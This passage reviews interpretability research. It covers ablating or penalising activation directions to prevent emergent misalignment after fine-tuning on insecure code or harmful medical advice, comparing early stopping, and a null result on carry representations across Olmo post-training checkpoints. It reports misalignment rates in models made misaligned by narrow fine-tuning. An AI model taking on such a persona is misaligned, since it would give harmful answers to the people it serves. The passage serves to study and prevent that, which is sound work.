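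*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) describes a method from Casademunt and colleagues. They found candidate directions with sparse autoencoders and with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. They removed the chosen directions on every forward pass of fine-tuning, then tested the model with nothing removed, so any improvement reflects what the model had learned. Emergent misalignment from insecure code fell about tenfold in a 32B coding model and about sixfold in a 24B model, which is evidence that the directions play a role in forming the misalignment.

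Drake and Eberstadt repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-32B with a single direction, the difference between the model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers. They also removed a direction from a model already fine-tuned on harmful medical advice. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| When they removed it | Training | Nothing removed | Misalignment direction removed | Random direction removed |
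|---|---|---|---|---|
| During training | Insecure code, low-rank | 4.75% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Afterwards | Medical advice, all weights | 21.4% | 9.8% | About 22% |

Low-rank training updates small added matrices instead of all the weights. With the direction removed during training, the model still wrote insecure code in 8.0% of code answers, compared with 10.4% for the random control, so most of that narrow habit remained. The second row shows that the finished medical model used its direction, but not that the direction was needed for misalignment to develop. The sizes of the two reductions also aren't comparable, because the data and training methods differ. A fair comparison would fine-tune two models on the same data, removing the direction from one during training and from the other afterward.

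In a third experiment, on a 7B model, Drake and Eberstadt subtracted the direction while training all the weights on medical advice. Misalignment rose from 24.2% to 49.7% on average over three seeds, while random vectors of the same length left it at or below its usual level. They conclude that removing a direction can backfire when the training data are openly harmful. But they subtracted a fixed amount, which can make the component along the direction large and negative, whereas removal sets it to zero. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) makes the same distinction, and misalignment fell in its removal experiments. The simple model also predicts that subtraction will increase misalignment for any kind of data.

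A related method penalises movement along chosen directions, much like the penalty on syntactic attention. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) applied this to features that rise or fall as misalignment develops. Its best setting reduced misalignment by about 95% with almost no loss of coherence. The penalty worked much less well when it paired features with the wrong directions of movement, so restricting change does not fully explain the effect.

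Concept ablation has also had weaker results. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tried using it to remove the traces that narrow training leaves in a model's activations. Ablating five directions in the middle layer reduced the traces only modestly in every model tested. Stopping training early is simpler, since concept ablation takes work to set up for each model. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models had on average learned 93% of the insecure-code task before misalignment appeared. Stopping at that point avoided 71% of misalignment cases while keeping at least 90% of task performance, though concept ablation offered a better trade-off.

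### A null result across post-training checkpoints

Chat models usually go through several stages of fine-tuning, and a mechanism might change between them. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) looked for such a change in how Olmo-3-7B-Instruct adds numbers. The model's three stages are supervised fine-tuning on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check.

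The study followed the carry in addition problems. In 47 + 38, for example, the units add up to 15, so a 1 carries into the tens. At the end of the prompt, classifiers could identify the incoming carry with 71% accuracy after the first stage and 74% after the last, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. Dalton then tried to switch the carry between 0 and 1 in problems where this should change only one digit of the answer.

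| Intervention | After the first stage | After the last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Steering along the classifier's direction: added preference for the predicted answer, compared with random directions | 0.004 nats | −0.002 nats |
| Swapping a learned subspace: exact predicted answer | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Patching eight tokens: exact predicted answer | 0% | 0% |

The gap in the second row is weak evidence that later training made the carry easier to control, because it is the difference between one success and eight in 64 attempts, and Dalton trained a separate subspace for each checkpoint. Both subspaces covered about half of the stream's dimensions, and swapping them often disturbed other digits.

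The 95% intervals for the steering effect run from −0.003 to 0.012 nats after the first stage and from −0.009 to 0.005 after the last, so they are consistent with only a tiny effect from that edit at one token and one layer. They provide much less evidence about the carry itself, because the model may spread it across many tokens and layers, represent it in a way no single direction captures, or add numbers without using carries. A positive control, such as using the same procedure to change one of the digits being added, would help separate these explanations from a faulty method. If the answer then changed correctly, the failure with carries would be more informative.

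These results also don't show that later training left the mechanism unchanged, because an intervention that fails at both checkpoints can't reveal a difference between them. Dalton did find that the last-stage model wrote more useful reasoning. On 100 problems, the first-stage model answered 89% correctly when continuing from its own reasoning and 96% when continuing from the last-stage model's. The experiment does not identify which internal change caused the improvement.
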